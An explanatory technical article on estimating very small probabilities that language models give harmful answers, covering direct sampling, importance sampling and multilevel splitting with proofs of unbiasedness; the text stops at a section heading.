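# Splitting estimators for rare harmful outputs of language models, and whether they stay unbiased under adaptive red-teaming

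## What is a rare-failure probability, and why does ordinary sampling miss it?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. The training mostly works, but a model may still give a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries, or once in a billion. A rare-failure probability is the chance that a model gives such an answer on a given try. Other fields have long needed to estimate such small probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the accident rate of commercial aircraft and the frequency of faults in mass production as examples, and points to statistical physics and computational chemistry for methods. Splitting, one of these methods, estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. In 2026 several research groups tried it on language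 models.

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $c$ and whatever tokens of the answer already exist, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$ as the product of these single steps:

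$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A language model's answer to a prompt is drawn from a distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers, but there are too many to add up, so it has to be estimated. For example, the small models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which makes about $10^{468}$ possible answers of a hundred tokens each.

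### What the number refers to

The failure probability is the chance that a model's output counts as harmful. It depends on the distribution of prompts, how tokens are sampled, and who or what decides whether an output is harmful, so it is undefined until all three are specified.

The prompts come from a fixed reference distribution, and the failure probability is defined relative to it. This distribution can be a day's traffic from real users, a uniform draw from a benchmark, or a single prompt with probability one. It can also be artificial. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions that draw each token of the prompt independently, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code.

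The way of picking tokens, or decoding rule, matters more than one might expect. At temperature 1 the software draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. At temperature 0 (greedy or argmax decoding) it always takes the most probable token, so the answer to a given prompt is always the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, first greedily and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Even the ranking of models moved: Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per request passed about 1,000.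 (The larger percentages are not themselves failure probabilities, since they grow with the number of tries. A request with a failure probability of only $10^{-4}$ has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000.)

The judge is the rule or classifier that decides whether a finished output counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues used a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful; a stricter threshold would have defined a different failure probability. A judge can also be another language model. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, suggests defining "writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs. Such judges make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the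 judge flags it, but the judge also flags one harmless answer in 100,000. About ten of every eleven flagged answers are then false alarms. No sampling method fixes this, because sampling estimates how often the judge flags an answer, whether or not the flag is correct.

### One prompt, many prompts, or both

The function $h(x, c)$ equals 1 if the judge counts answer $x$ to prompt $c$ as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The long-run average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so any failure probability is also an average, or expectation, written $\mathbb{E}$.

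With one prompt and random answers, the failure probability is

$$Q(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[h(x, c)],$$

where the subscript means that $x$ varies according to the model's distribution of answers to $c$. Angell and colleagues estimate this quantity, separately for each request.

Wu and Hilton keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt. If $D$ is the reference distribution and $M(c)$ the one answer that greedy decoding gives to $c$, the failure probability is

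$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[h(M(c), c)].$$

In their experiments, an answer was a single token, and a "failure" meant that the model's top choice was a specific target token. This is very different from harmful advice, but it let them define the event exactly and check their estimates against very large samples.

When users send varying prompts and the model answers at random, both sources of chance operate, and

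$$P = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[h(x, c)] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[Q(c)].$$

This is the average of the single-prompt failure probabilities, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A model that fails once in a million answers whatever the prompt has $P = 10^{-6}$, and so does a model that fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. An attacker gains nothing by choosing prompts for the first model, but one who finds a failing prompt for the second can get a harmful answer every time.

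### What direct sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability $p$ is to draw $n$ independent outputs, using the stated reference distribution and decoding rule, and report the fraction that fail. This is called direct sampling, or direct Monte Carlo. An estimator is a rule for turning random draws into an estimate, so its estimates vary from run to run. Its bias is the difference between the average estimate over many runs and the true value, and an estimator is unbiased if that difference is zero. Its variance is the average squared distance of an estimate from the average estimate. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is a typical size for that distance.

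For rare events, it makes sense to use the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the true value. An error of 0.001 is negligible if the true value is 0.3, but it is a thousand times the true value if that is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can leave real failure modes undetected, while overestimates raise false alarms or misdirect auditors.

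The relative error of direct sampling takes a few lines to derive. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if draw $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Its average is $p$. Because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the average of $Y_i^2$ is also $p$, and the variance, which equals the average of the square minus the square of the average, is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The estimate $\hat{p}$ is the mean of $n$ such draws. Its average is $p$, so direct sampling is unbiased. Variances of independent draws add, and dividing a sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the variance of $\hat{p}$ is $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives

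$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, which takes about $10^8$ draws at $p = 10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues say that estimating a probability of $10^{-5}$ takes around $10^6$ samples. That would yield about ten failures, and by the formula, the relative error would still be roughly 32%.

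With far fewer draws, the estimator is still unbiased but no longer useful. At $p = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, about 99 runs in 100 contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one failure and give an estimate of $10^{-4}$, which is 100 times too high. The average over all runs is $p$, but no single run can give an estimate close to it. Wu and Hilton note that when $p$ is well below $1/n$, the sample mean is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

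Their own experiment shows how quickly the number of samples needed grows as failures get rarer. To get reference values for target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each distribution. With that many samples, the formula gives a relative error of about 0.5% at a probability of $10^{-5}$ and about 48% at $10^{-9}$. The methods they tested had only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling has a 48% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure probability is $10^{-5}$, and less than a 1% chance if it is $10^{-7}$.

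A run with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-np}$ falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If $p$ were above $3/n$, a run with no failures would have less than a 5% chance, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on $p$. The 95% means that, whatever the true $p$, this procedure gives a bound that is too low in at most about one run in twenty. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries for about a quarter of the requests. For any one of those requests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

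| True failure probability | Draws for 10% relative error | Failure-free draws for a 95% bound at that value | Chance that 10,000 draws show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 9,900 | 300 | practically zero |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 million | 30,000 | 37% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 3 million | 99% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 3 billion | 99.999% |

### Why anyone needs numbers this small

A rare-failure probability is worth estimating, even when it takes a hundred million answers, mainly because language models are used so heavily. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of an analysis from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. If one message in a million led to a harmful answer, there would be 2,500 harmful answers a day. The volume has probably grown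 since. ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users then, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion for the company.

The multiplication is valid only if the reference distribution is the traffic itself. A failure probability of $10^{-6}$ on requests for bomb-making instructions does not imply 2,500 failures a day, because most users ask for something else. The product is also an expected number of failures, which is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, and in a footnote they equate the chance of at least one failure with the expected number, 1. The chance is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. The two are nearly equal only when the expected number is far below 1.

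ARC adds that some behaviour might be so catastrophic that a single occurrence is unacceptable, and that a developer who trains on far fewer inputs than the model will receive in use cannot count on training alone to make it rare enough. Inputs that are very rare in testing can also become common later, by accident or because an adversary chooses them. Jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training, are a familiar example. A tiny failure probability under one reference distribution is therefore a warning that failures could be more common under another.

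### Sampling elsewhere, and searching

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the difference by weighting. Suppose an answer either fails, with probability $10^{-6}$, or doesn't, and the proposal gives each outcome probability one half. Each failure is counted with its importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the distribution of interest to its probability under the proposal, which is $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. Non-failures count as zero. On average, half the draws contribute $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and the rest contribute nothing, so the estimate has mean $10^{-6}$ and is unbiased. The same variance calculation now gives a relative error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred draws are as accurate as a hundred million under direct sampling. Real cases are much harder,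 since failures take countless forms and nobody knows them all beforehand. If the proposal gives some failures probability zero, the estimate is too low on average. If it makes some far rarer than they are under the distribution of interest, they appear seldom and with enormous weights, so the variance is high again. Even so, Angell and colleagues used deliberately unsafe versions of a model as proposals and matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

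Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model fail, and ARC uses the word for finding inputs on which the rare event occurs. People can search by trying out phrasings by hand, or programs can mutate prompts automatically. In adaptive red-teaming, they choose each new prompt based on earlier answers, dropping prompts the model refused and developing those that nearly worked. This is an efficient way to find failures. Finding one proves that failures exist and often shows what they look like, which a probability alone does not. But the share of a red team's attempts that succeed isn't a failure probability in the sense defined here, because it isn't measured over a fixed distribution of prompts.

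The derivations for direct sampling all assumed $n$ independent draws from one distribution, fixed before the first draw. Importance sampling lets the evaluator draw from a different distribution, provided the weights can correct for the difference. In adaptive red-teaming, each new prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. Splitting also uses earlier results to decide where to sample next, yet Liu and colleagues prove that their version is exactly unbiased, so this dependence does not necessarily make an estimator biased. The question is which guarantees, especially unbiasedness, still hold when people or programs choose prompts adaptively, and which failure probability the result estimates.

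## How does splitting estimate a very small probability?

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951, in a paper about particles passing through nuclear shielding. They credited the idea to John von Neumann, according to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021). A good shield absorbs nearly every particle, so an ordinary simulation spends almost all its time on particles that never get through. Kahn and Harris therefore split a simulated particle in two each time it entered a more important region. Each half carries half the original's weight and then follows its own path, according to the passage quoted in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999). Others reinvented the method many times, for example to estimate how often telecommunications networks lose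 data and to simulate polymer chains.

The word "particle" now means any sample that the algorithm keeps, copies or discards. For a language model, it can be a prompt, a partial answer or a complete answer.

### From one rare event to several common ones

Splitting requires a score function $S$, which measures how close each sample is to failure, and a series of increasing thresholds, or levels, $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \cdots < \gamma_m$. (Other fields call the score function an importance function or a reaction coordinate.) The evaluator chooses $S$ and the levels so that a sample reaches the last level exactly when the judge counts it as a failure.

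A sample that reaches level $k$ has also reached level $k-1$. The chance of reaching level $k$, given level $k-1$, is therefore $P(S \ge \gamma_k)$ divided by $P(S \ge \gamma_{k-1})$. When we multiply these ratios, everything cancels except the last numerator, which leaves the failure probability:

$$p = P(S \ge \gamma_1) \times P(S \ge \gamma_2 \mid S \ge \gamma_1) \times \cdots \times P(S \ge \gamma_m \mid S \ge \gamma_{m-1}).$$

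Hodgson and colleagues use an example where every factor is known. They consider the probability that Brownian motion, a continuous random path, starts at 1 and reaches $3^{18}$ (about 387 million) before it hits 0. From any height, the chance of tripling before hitting 0 is exactly one third. Levels at 3, 9, 27 and so on therefore give 18 factors of one third, and their product is about $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$. With direct sampling, it would take about 387 million paths on average to see one success. Splitting with a thousand particles at each level simulates 18,000 stretches of path, and about a third of them reach the next level.

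The factorisation is exact for any score function, as long as the top level contains exactly the outputs that the judge counts as failures. A poor score function makes the factors harder to estimate, but their product is still $p$. A mismatch at the top level is worse, because if some failures never reach it, the algorithm estimates only the probability of the others. One remedy is to give the top score to every output that the judge counts as a failure.

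### The algorithm, and one run by hand

With fixed levels and a fixed number of particles $N$, splitting goes like this:

1. Draw $N$ independent particles from the distribution of interest.
2. Count the particles that reach the next level. If there are $N_k$ of them at level $k$, record the fraction $\hat{p}_k = N_k/N$.
3. If there are none, stop and report zero. If this was the last level, go to step 5. Otherwise discard the particles that fell short and make $N$ copies of the survivors, picking a survivor at random for each copy.
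4. Refresh each copy, which means changing it at random in a way that respects the fact that it has reached the current level. Return to step 2.
5. Report the product $\hat{p} = \hat{p}_1 \hat{p}_2 \cdots \hat{p}_m$.

Take ten particles and three levels. Three of the first ten reach level 1, so the first fraction is 0.3. The algorithm makes ten copies of these three, perhaps four of one, five of another and one of the third, and refreshes them. Two of the ten refreshed particles reach level 2, which gives 0.2. The algorithm makes ten copies of those two and refreshes them, and four reach the last level, which gives 0.4. The estimate is

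$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.024.$$

Four of the last ten particles failed, but this 40% failure rate applies only to particles that had already reached level 2. Under Kahn and Harris's weighting, each of the last ten particles has a weight of $0.3 \times 0.2 / 10 = 0.006$, so the four failures give an estimated overall failure probability of 0.024.

The run simulated thirty particles in all. With thirty draws, direct sampling can give an estimate of 0 or 1/30 (about 0.033) but nothing in between, and if the true probability is 0.024, it gives 0 about 48% of the time. The splitting run can give nonzero estimates as small as 1/1000. Its estimate is still very rough, since the same run with one survivor at level 2 instead of two would have given 0.012.

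Kahn and Harris's rule, now known as fixed splitting, gives every survivor the same number of copies, $R$, so the number of particles varies from level to level. If the simulation starts with $N_0$ particles, the estimate is the number that reach the last level divided by $N_0 R^{m-1}$. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, warn that this method is extremely sensitive to $R$, because the number of particles explodes if $R$ is too large and hardly any reach the target if it is too small. They usually prefer to keep the number of particles fixed at $N$, even though the computer then has to store all the survivors of a level before it can copy any. They also describe a more even way of copying, which keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy. With three survivors and ten copies, for example, one survivor picked at random gets four copies and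 the other two get three each.

### Two ways to refresh a copy

Without the refreshing step, ten copies of three survivors would contain no more information than the three survivors. How to refresh the copies depends on whether each particle is a process that unfolds in time.

A chatbot's answer is a random process that unfolds in steps, since the model produces it token by token. For such a process, the algorithm keeps each copy's path up to the moment when the score first reached the level, and redraws the rest. Suppose the score function rates partial answers, and an answer first reaches level 1 at its twelfth token. Every copy keeps those twelve tokens, and the model generates a new continuation for each. The probability of the next token depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so a new continuation has the same distribution as the original one had from that point.

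For these processes, a path "reaches a level" if its score gets there at some point, even if it drops again later. The algorithm should cut the path at the first arrival, which it can detect without looking ahead. It can identify the highest score only after seeing the whole answer, so cutting there would select partial answers by what came next, and a fresh continuation would no longer have the right distribution. Hodgson and colleagues study continuous processes, and a simulation of such a process usually checks the path only at chosen instants. It can miss a crossing in between, which biases the estimate. With text, software can avoid this by checking the score after every token.

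A prompt drawn whole from a reference distribution has no "rest" to redraw. For a static object like this, the algorithm uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a series of random changes, each depending only on the current state. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under the distribution of interest. Given that a particle has reached level $k$, its distribution is

$$f_k(x) = \frac{f(x)}{P(S \ge \gamma_k)} \quad \text{if } S(x) \ge \gamma_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

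Let $K(x, y)$ be the probability that a move takes $x$ to $y$. The move leaves $f_k$ unchanged if

$$\sum_x f_k(x)\, K(x, y) = f_k(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If a particle has distribution $f_k$ before the move, it still has distribution $f_k$ afterwards, even though the move may have changed the particle.

Such moves are easy to build from proposals that are balanced under $f$, meaning that $f(x)\,q(x, y) = f(y)\,q(y, x)$, where $q(x, y)$ is the probability of proposing $y$ from $x$. We accept a proposal if it still reaches the current level, and otherwise stay at $x$. For any two different states above the level, $K(x, y) = q(x, y)$, so dividing the balance equation by $P(S \ge \gamma_k)$ gives $f_k(x)K(x, y) = f_k(y)K(y, x)$. Summing both sides over $x$ gives the required condition, $\sum_x f_k(x)K(x, y) = f_k(y)$, because the probabilities of all moves from $y$ (including staying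 put) add up to 1.

For example, suppose the particle is a roll of three dice, the score is their sum, and the current level is 15. From (6, 5, 4), the algorithm picks a die at random and rolls it again. If it picks the third die, it accepts a new roll of 4, 5 or 6, which keeps the sum at 15 or more. It rejects a 1, 2 or 3, and the particle stays at (6, 5, 4). The same method works for a prompt, with tokens in place of dice, if the reference distribution draws the tokens independently.

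### Splitting as sequential Monte Carlo

Splitting belongs to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that carry a population of samples through a sequence of distributions. Another member, the particle filter, tracks a hidden signal from noisy observations. Künsch (2013) describes its cycle in *Particle filters*. The filter first resamples, dropping particles with low weights and making many copies of those with high weights. It then moves each particle at random, as the signal would move, and reweights it by how well it fits the next observation. In splitting, the weight is 1 for a particle that reaches the next level and 0 for one that doesn't. *Limit Theorems for the Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Cérou, LeGland and colleagues, 2005) calls copying the survivors "selection" and refreshing them "mutation", terms borrowed from genetics.

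The mutation step uses the system's original probabilities. In *Genealogical Particle Analysis of Rare Events*, Del Moral and Garnier (2005) see this as the main practical difference from importance sampling, where the user has to guess a suitable proposal distribution.

At each level, these methods estimate a normalising constant, the number we divide a set of weights by to make them add up to 1. In the formula for $f_k$, this constant is $P(S \ge \gamma_k)$. At the last level, it is the failure probability.

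Splitting can use gradual weights instead of sharp cut-offs. Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet (2006), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Rare Events*, use weights that rise smoothly with the score and make them steeper over thousands of small steps. On a test problem with a true probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$, they ran this ten times with 100 particles, and the natural logarithm of the estimate averaged −43.61, against a true value of −43.63. But they compute the normalising constant by numerical integration, so the proof that products of surviving fractions are unbiased doesn't apply to their estimate.

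### Why the estimate is unbiased

Each generation descends from the one before, so the average of each fraction $\hat{p}_k$ depends on what happened earlier. We therefore can't prove that the product has the right average by assuming that each fraction does whatever happened earlier.

Suppose a model's answer opens with "Sure" or "Well", each with probability 1/2, and both openings reach level 1. An answer that opens with "Sure" always reaches level 2 and then fails. One that opens with "Well" reaches level 2 half the time and never fails. The probability of failure is then 1/2, the probability of reaching level 2 is 3/4, and the probability of failing after reaching level 2 is 2/3.

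Now run splitting with two particles. After the first round of copying, both particles open with "Sure" with probability 3/8, both with "Well" with probability 3/8, and there is one of each with probability 1/4. That leads to these outcomes:

| Particles that reach level 2 | Probability | Average fraction that fail at the next stage | Contribution to the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19/32 | 14/19 (0.74) | 14/32 |
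| One | 10/32 | 2/5 (0.40) | 2/32 |
| Neither | 3/32 | none left | 0 |

The last fraction should average 2/3, but it averages 0.74 after two survivors and 0.40 after one, because two survivors are more likely to have opened with "Sure". The contributions still add up to 16/32, which is exactly the right answer. Künsch notes that particle filters behave the same way, in that the product is exactly unbiased although a single factor generally isn't.

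The short proof that L'Ecuyer and colleagues give, taken from Garvels's 2000 thesis, relies on the false step. According to Hodgson and colleagues, Amrein and Künsch found and repaired a problem in Garvels's argument in 2011. The repaired proof works backwards from the last level. Hodgson and colleagues write it out for fixed splitting, and with a fixed $N$ it goes as follows.

Suppose a single particle goes through the same stages without being copied. It has to reach level 1, then the algorithm refreshes it, then it has to reach level 2, and so on. Let $v_k(x)$ be the probability that such a particle, in state $x$ just before the check against level $k$, passes that level and all later ones. At the last level, $v_m(x)$ is 1 if $x$ reaches it and 0 if not. At an earlier level, $v_k(x)$ is 0 if $x$ does not reach level $k$. Otherwise it is the expected value of $v_{k+1}$ after the algorithm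 refreshes $x$.

The claim is that, given the particles $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ that are about to face level $k$, the rest of the product has the average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_k\, \hat{p}_{k+1} \cdots \hat{p}_m \mid x_1, \ldots, x_N] = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_k(x_i).$$

This holds at the last level because the fraction of the $N$ particles that reach it is the mean of their $v_m$ values, each of which is zero or one.

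Now suppose the claim holds at level $k+1$, and go back one level. Once we know the particles facing level $k$, the fraction $\hat{p}_k = N_k/N$ is a known number. By assumption, the factors after it have the same average as $v_{k+1}$ over the new particles. Each new particle is a refreshed copy of a survivor picked at random, so its expected value of $v_{k+1}$ is the mean of $v_k$ over the $N_k$ survivors. Therefore

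$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_k \cdots \hat{p}_m \mid x_1, \ldots, x_N] = \frac{N_k}{N} \times \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{\text{survivors}} v_k(x_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_k(x_i).$$

The random number $N_k$ cancels. The last sum can include the particles that fell short, because their $v_k$ is 0. If no particle survived, both sides are 0. So the claim holds at level $k$ too, and repeating the step takes us back to level 1.

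The first particles are independent draws from $f$, so the average estimate is the average of $v_1$ under $f$, which is the probability that a single particle passes every level. This probability doesn't depend on the number of particles, $N$, so the result holds for any $N$.

It remains to show that this probability equals $p$. With path redrawing, a lone particle that pauses at each level and then continues is an ordinary run of the process, so it fails with probability $p$. With Markov chain moves, the particle starts with distribution $f$, and if it passes level 1 it has distribution $f_1$. The moves leave $f_1$ unchanged, so it passes level 2 with probability $P(S \ge \gamma_2 \mid S \ge \gamma_1)$, and if it does, it has distribution $f_2$. Repeating this argument at each later level gives every factor of the factorisation, and their product is $p$. L'Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese (2018)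 prove this step in *On a Generalized Splitting Method for Sampling from a Conditional Distribution*, for a version that starts each run from a single particle.

The proof assumes that the levels are fixed before the run. Setting them during the run, based on the scores of the current particles, requires a different argument, which is the subject of *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015).

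### Slow moves, inexact starts and dead runs

The proof doesn't require the moves to mix, meaning to carry a particle quickly away from where it started, although mixing is the usual concern in Markov chain Monte Carlo. Even moves that never change anything qualify, because they leave every distribution unchanged. In this worst case, a particle passes all the levels only if the initial draw it came from was already a failure, and the average estimate, given the first $N$ particles, is the fraction of them that fail. The method is then direct sampling with $N$ draws plus some extra noise from the random copying, so the estimate is still unbiased but useless for a rare event. Better moves lower the variance because copies of the same survivor spread out and no longer all succeed or fail together.

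The first draws must come exactly from the reference distribution. If an evaluator started instead from prompts already known to cause failures, and used the same moves that leave every particle where it is, every particle would pass every level and the estimate would be 1. A move that preserves a distribution keeps particles in it if they already follow it, but may take a very long time to bring them to it if they don't. Exact draws are usually easy to get for language models, since they only require drawing prompts from the reference distribution and sampling answers from the model.

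When all of a run's particles die, the run reports zero. The average over runs is unbiased only if it includes these zeros, even when we know that $p$ isn't zero, because they offset the runs that come out too high. If an evaluator drops them, the expected result is $p$ divided by the probability that a run ends with at least one failure, which is too high whenever all of a run's particles can die. In the two-particle example, 13 runs in 32 end with no failure, and the others average $16/19$, or 0.84, instead of 0.5. Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019) likewise note in *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* that counting an empty run as 0 does no harm, but repeating the run until it isn't empty biases the estimate.

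When an event is very rare, a single run's estimate can be far from the true probability. Johansen and colleagues ran Del Moral and Garnier's method ten times, with 1,000 particles each, on a problem with a true probability of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Nine runs never reached the rare event, so their estimates were zero. The tenth run's estimate was about 39 times too high. The average of all ten estimates was about four times too high.

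Another way to prevent extinction is to keep simulating at each level until a set number $H$ of particles have survived. Cérou and colleagues analyse a version that estimates each factor as $H$ divided by the number of particles simulated, but this estimate is biased. With $H = 1$ and a true chance of 0.1, it averages about 0.26, because every success on the first try counts as 1. When $H$ is at least 2, subtracting 1 from both $H$ and the number of particles simulated before dividing removes the bias at a single level.

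An evaluator may also want to read the failures from a run to see what typical ones look like. Those failures may not be a representative sample, even if the probability estimate is unbiased. L'Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese show that a failure picked at random from one run generally has the wrong distribution, because runs with many failures can produce different kinds of failure from runs with few. They propose pooling the failures from many independent runs, which gives more weight to runs with more failures. As the number of runs grows, the distribution of a failure picked at random from the pool approaches the correct one. Runs with no failures can be left out for this purpose, since they add nothing to the pool.

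## Is the estimate still unbiased when the algorithm sets its own levels?

With fixed levels, an evaluator must choose every level before seeing any scores. The last level is set where failure begins, but the others are guesses. If a level is too high, no particle reaches it and the estimate is zero. If the levels are too close together, the run uses most of its computation on stages that nearly every particle passes. Cérou and Guyader (2014) note in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that if one could estimate the factors independently, the best spacing would make them all equal. Finding that spacing in advance would require knowing how the scores are distributed far out in the tail, which is roughly what the run is meant to estimate.

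Many users therefore let the algorithm set the levels as it goes. This is adaptive splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation. With $N$ particles, of which the algorithm discards $k$ in each round, it goes like this:

1. Draw $N$ particles from the distribution of interest.
2. Find the $k$-th lowest score and call it $L$. If $L$ has reached the point where failure begins, go to step 4.
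3. Discard the $k$ lowest particles, replace them with new particles above $L$, and return to step 2.
4. Report $\hat{p} = C\,(1 - k/N)^J$, where $J$ is the number of completed rounds and $C$ is the fraction of the current particles that fail.

The proof for fixed levels doesn't apply here, because it relied on the random number of survivors cancelling. When the algorithm sets its own levels, the fraction of survivors is always $1 - k/N$, so it contains no information, and the level is random instead. The algorithm also uses the same particles to choose each level and to count how many survive it.

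When the algorithm sets its own levels, each round seems to make the estimate too low. If two particles have scores drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the algorithm sets the level at the lower score, discards that particle and multiplies the estimate by 1/2. But the lower score is 1/3 on average, so a new draw would exceed it with an average probability of 2/3.

### The ideal case

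The factor of 1/2 is exactly right, at least if the algorithm can draw independent new particles from the exact distribution above any level. Suppose it can, and suppose also that $k = 1$ and that the score has a continuous distribution, so two independent draws never tie.

Let $G(s)$ be the probability that a random draw scores above $s$, and give each particle the number $T = -\log G(S)$. Higher scores have higher values of $T$. For a continuous score, $G(S)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so

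$$P(T > t) = P(G(S) < e^{-t}) = e^{-t}.$$

This is the exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the score function was. A particle fails when its $T$ is at least $-\log p$.

The lowest of $N$ independent values of $T$ exceeds $t$ only if all of them do, which has probability $e^{-Nt}$. The first level is therefore exponential with mean $1/N$. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so given that $T$ exceeds $t$, the excess $T - t$ is again exponential with mean 1. After the algorithm replaces the lowest particle, the excesses of all $N$ particles over the level are independent and exponential with mean 1, so the gap to the next level is again exponential with mean $1/N$. The same holds for every later gap. Points separated by independent exponential gaps with the same mean form a Poisson process, so $J$, the number of levels below $-\log p$, has a Poisson distribution with mean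 $\lambda = -N \log p$.

If each round multiplies the estimate by a factor $c$, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[c^J] = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda} \frac{\lambda^j}{j!}\, c^j = e^{-\lambda(1-c)} = p^{N(1-c)}.$$

This equals $p$ when $c = 1 - 1/N$, and for no other factor. (With $k = 1$ the run stops only when the lowest particle fails, so every particle fails and $C$ is 1.)

For example, with $N = 100$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, a run takes about 1,382 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 37. A run of exactly 1,382 rounds gives an estimate of $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is slightly low. A run with 37 fewer rounds gives $1.35 \times 10^{-6}$, and one with 37 more gives $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Short runs overestimate $p$ by more than long runs underestimate it, and the average over all runs is exactly $10^{-6}$.

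With two particles, the correct factor for each round is 1/2. Let $B$ be the share of the remaining probability that lies above the new level. If the probability still to be estimated was $q$ before the round, it is $q/B$ afterwards, so the factor has to offset the average of $1/B$. That average is 2 when the level is the lower of two uniform scores. A factor of 2/3 may seem natural because it is the average of $B$, but it would give an average estimate of $p^{2/3}$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ that is $10^{-4}$, a hundred times too high.

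Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, proved that the estimate is unbiased for every $k$. Earlier work had covered only $k = 1$. They derive an equation for the average estimate as a function of the starting level and check that the true probability solves it. A shorter argument tracks a running estimate, defined as the product of the factors so far times the fraction of current particles that fail. Suppose the next level is $L$, and a draw from above $L$ fails with probability $r$. Given $L$, the $N - k$ survivors are independent draws from above it, and the discarded particles don't fail, so the fraction of all $N$ particles that fail averages $(1 - k/N)\,r$. After the replacement, there are $N$ independent draws from above $L$, and the fraction that fail averages $r$, but the product has gained a factor of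 $1 - k/N$, so the average running estimate is unchanged. It starts as the failure rate among $N$ ordinary draws, which averages $p$, so it also averages $p$ at the end.

Exact draws from above a level are rarely available. Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption that they are available "a severe limitation", and for a language model it would require sampling nearly harmful answers at will. In practice, algorithms instead copy survivors and refresh the copies.

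### Answers that unfold token by token

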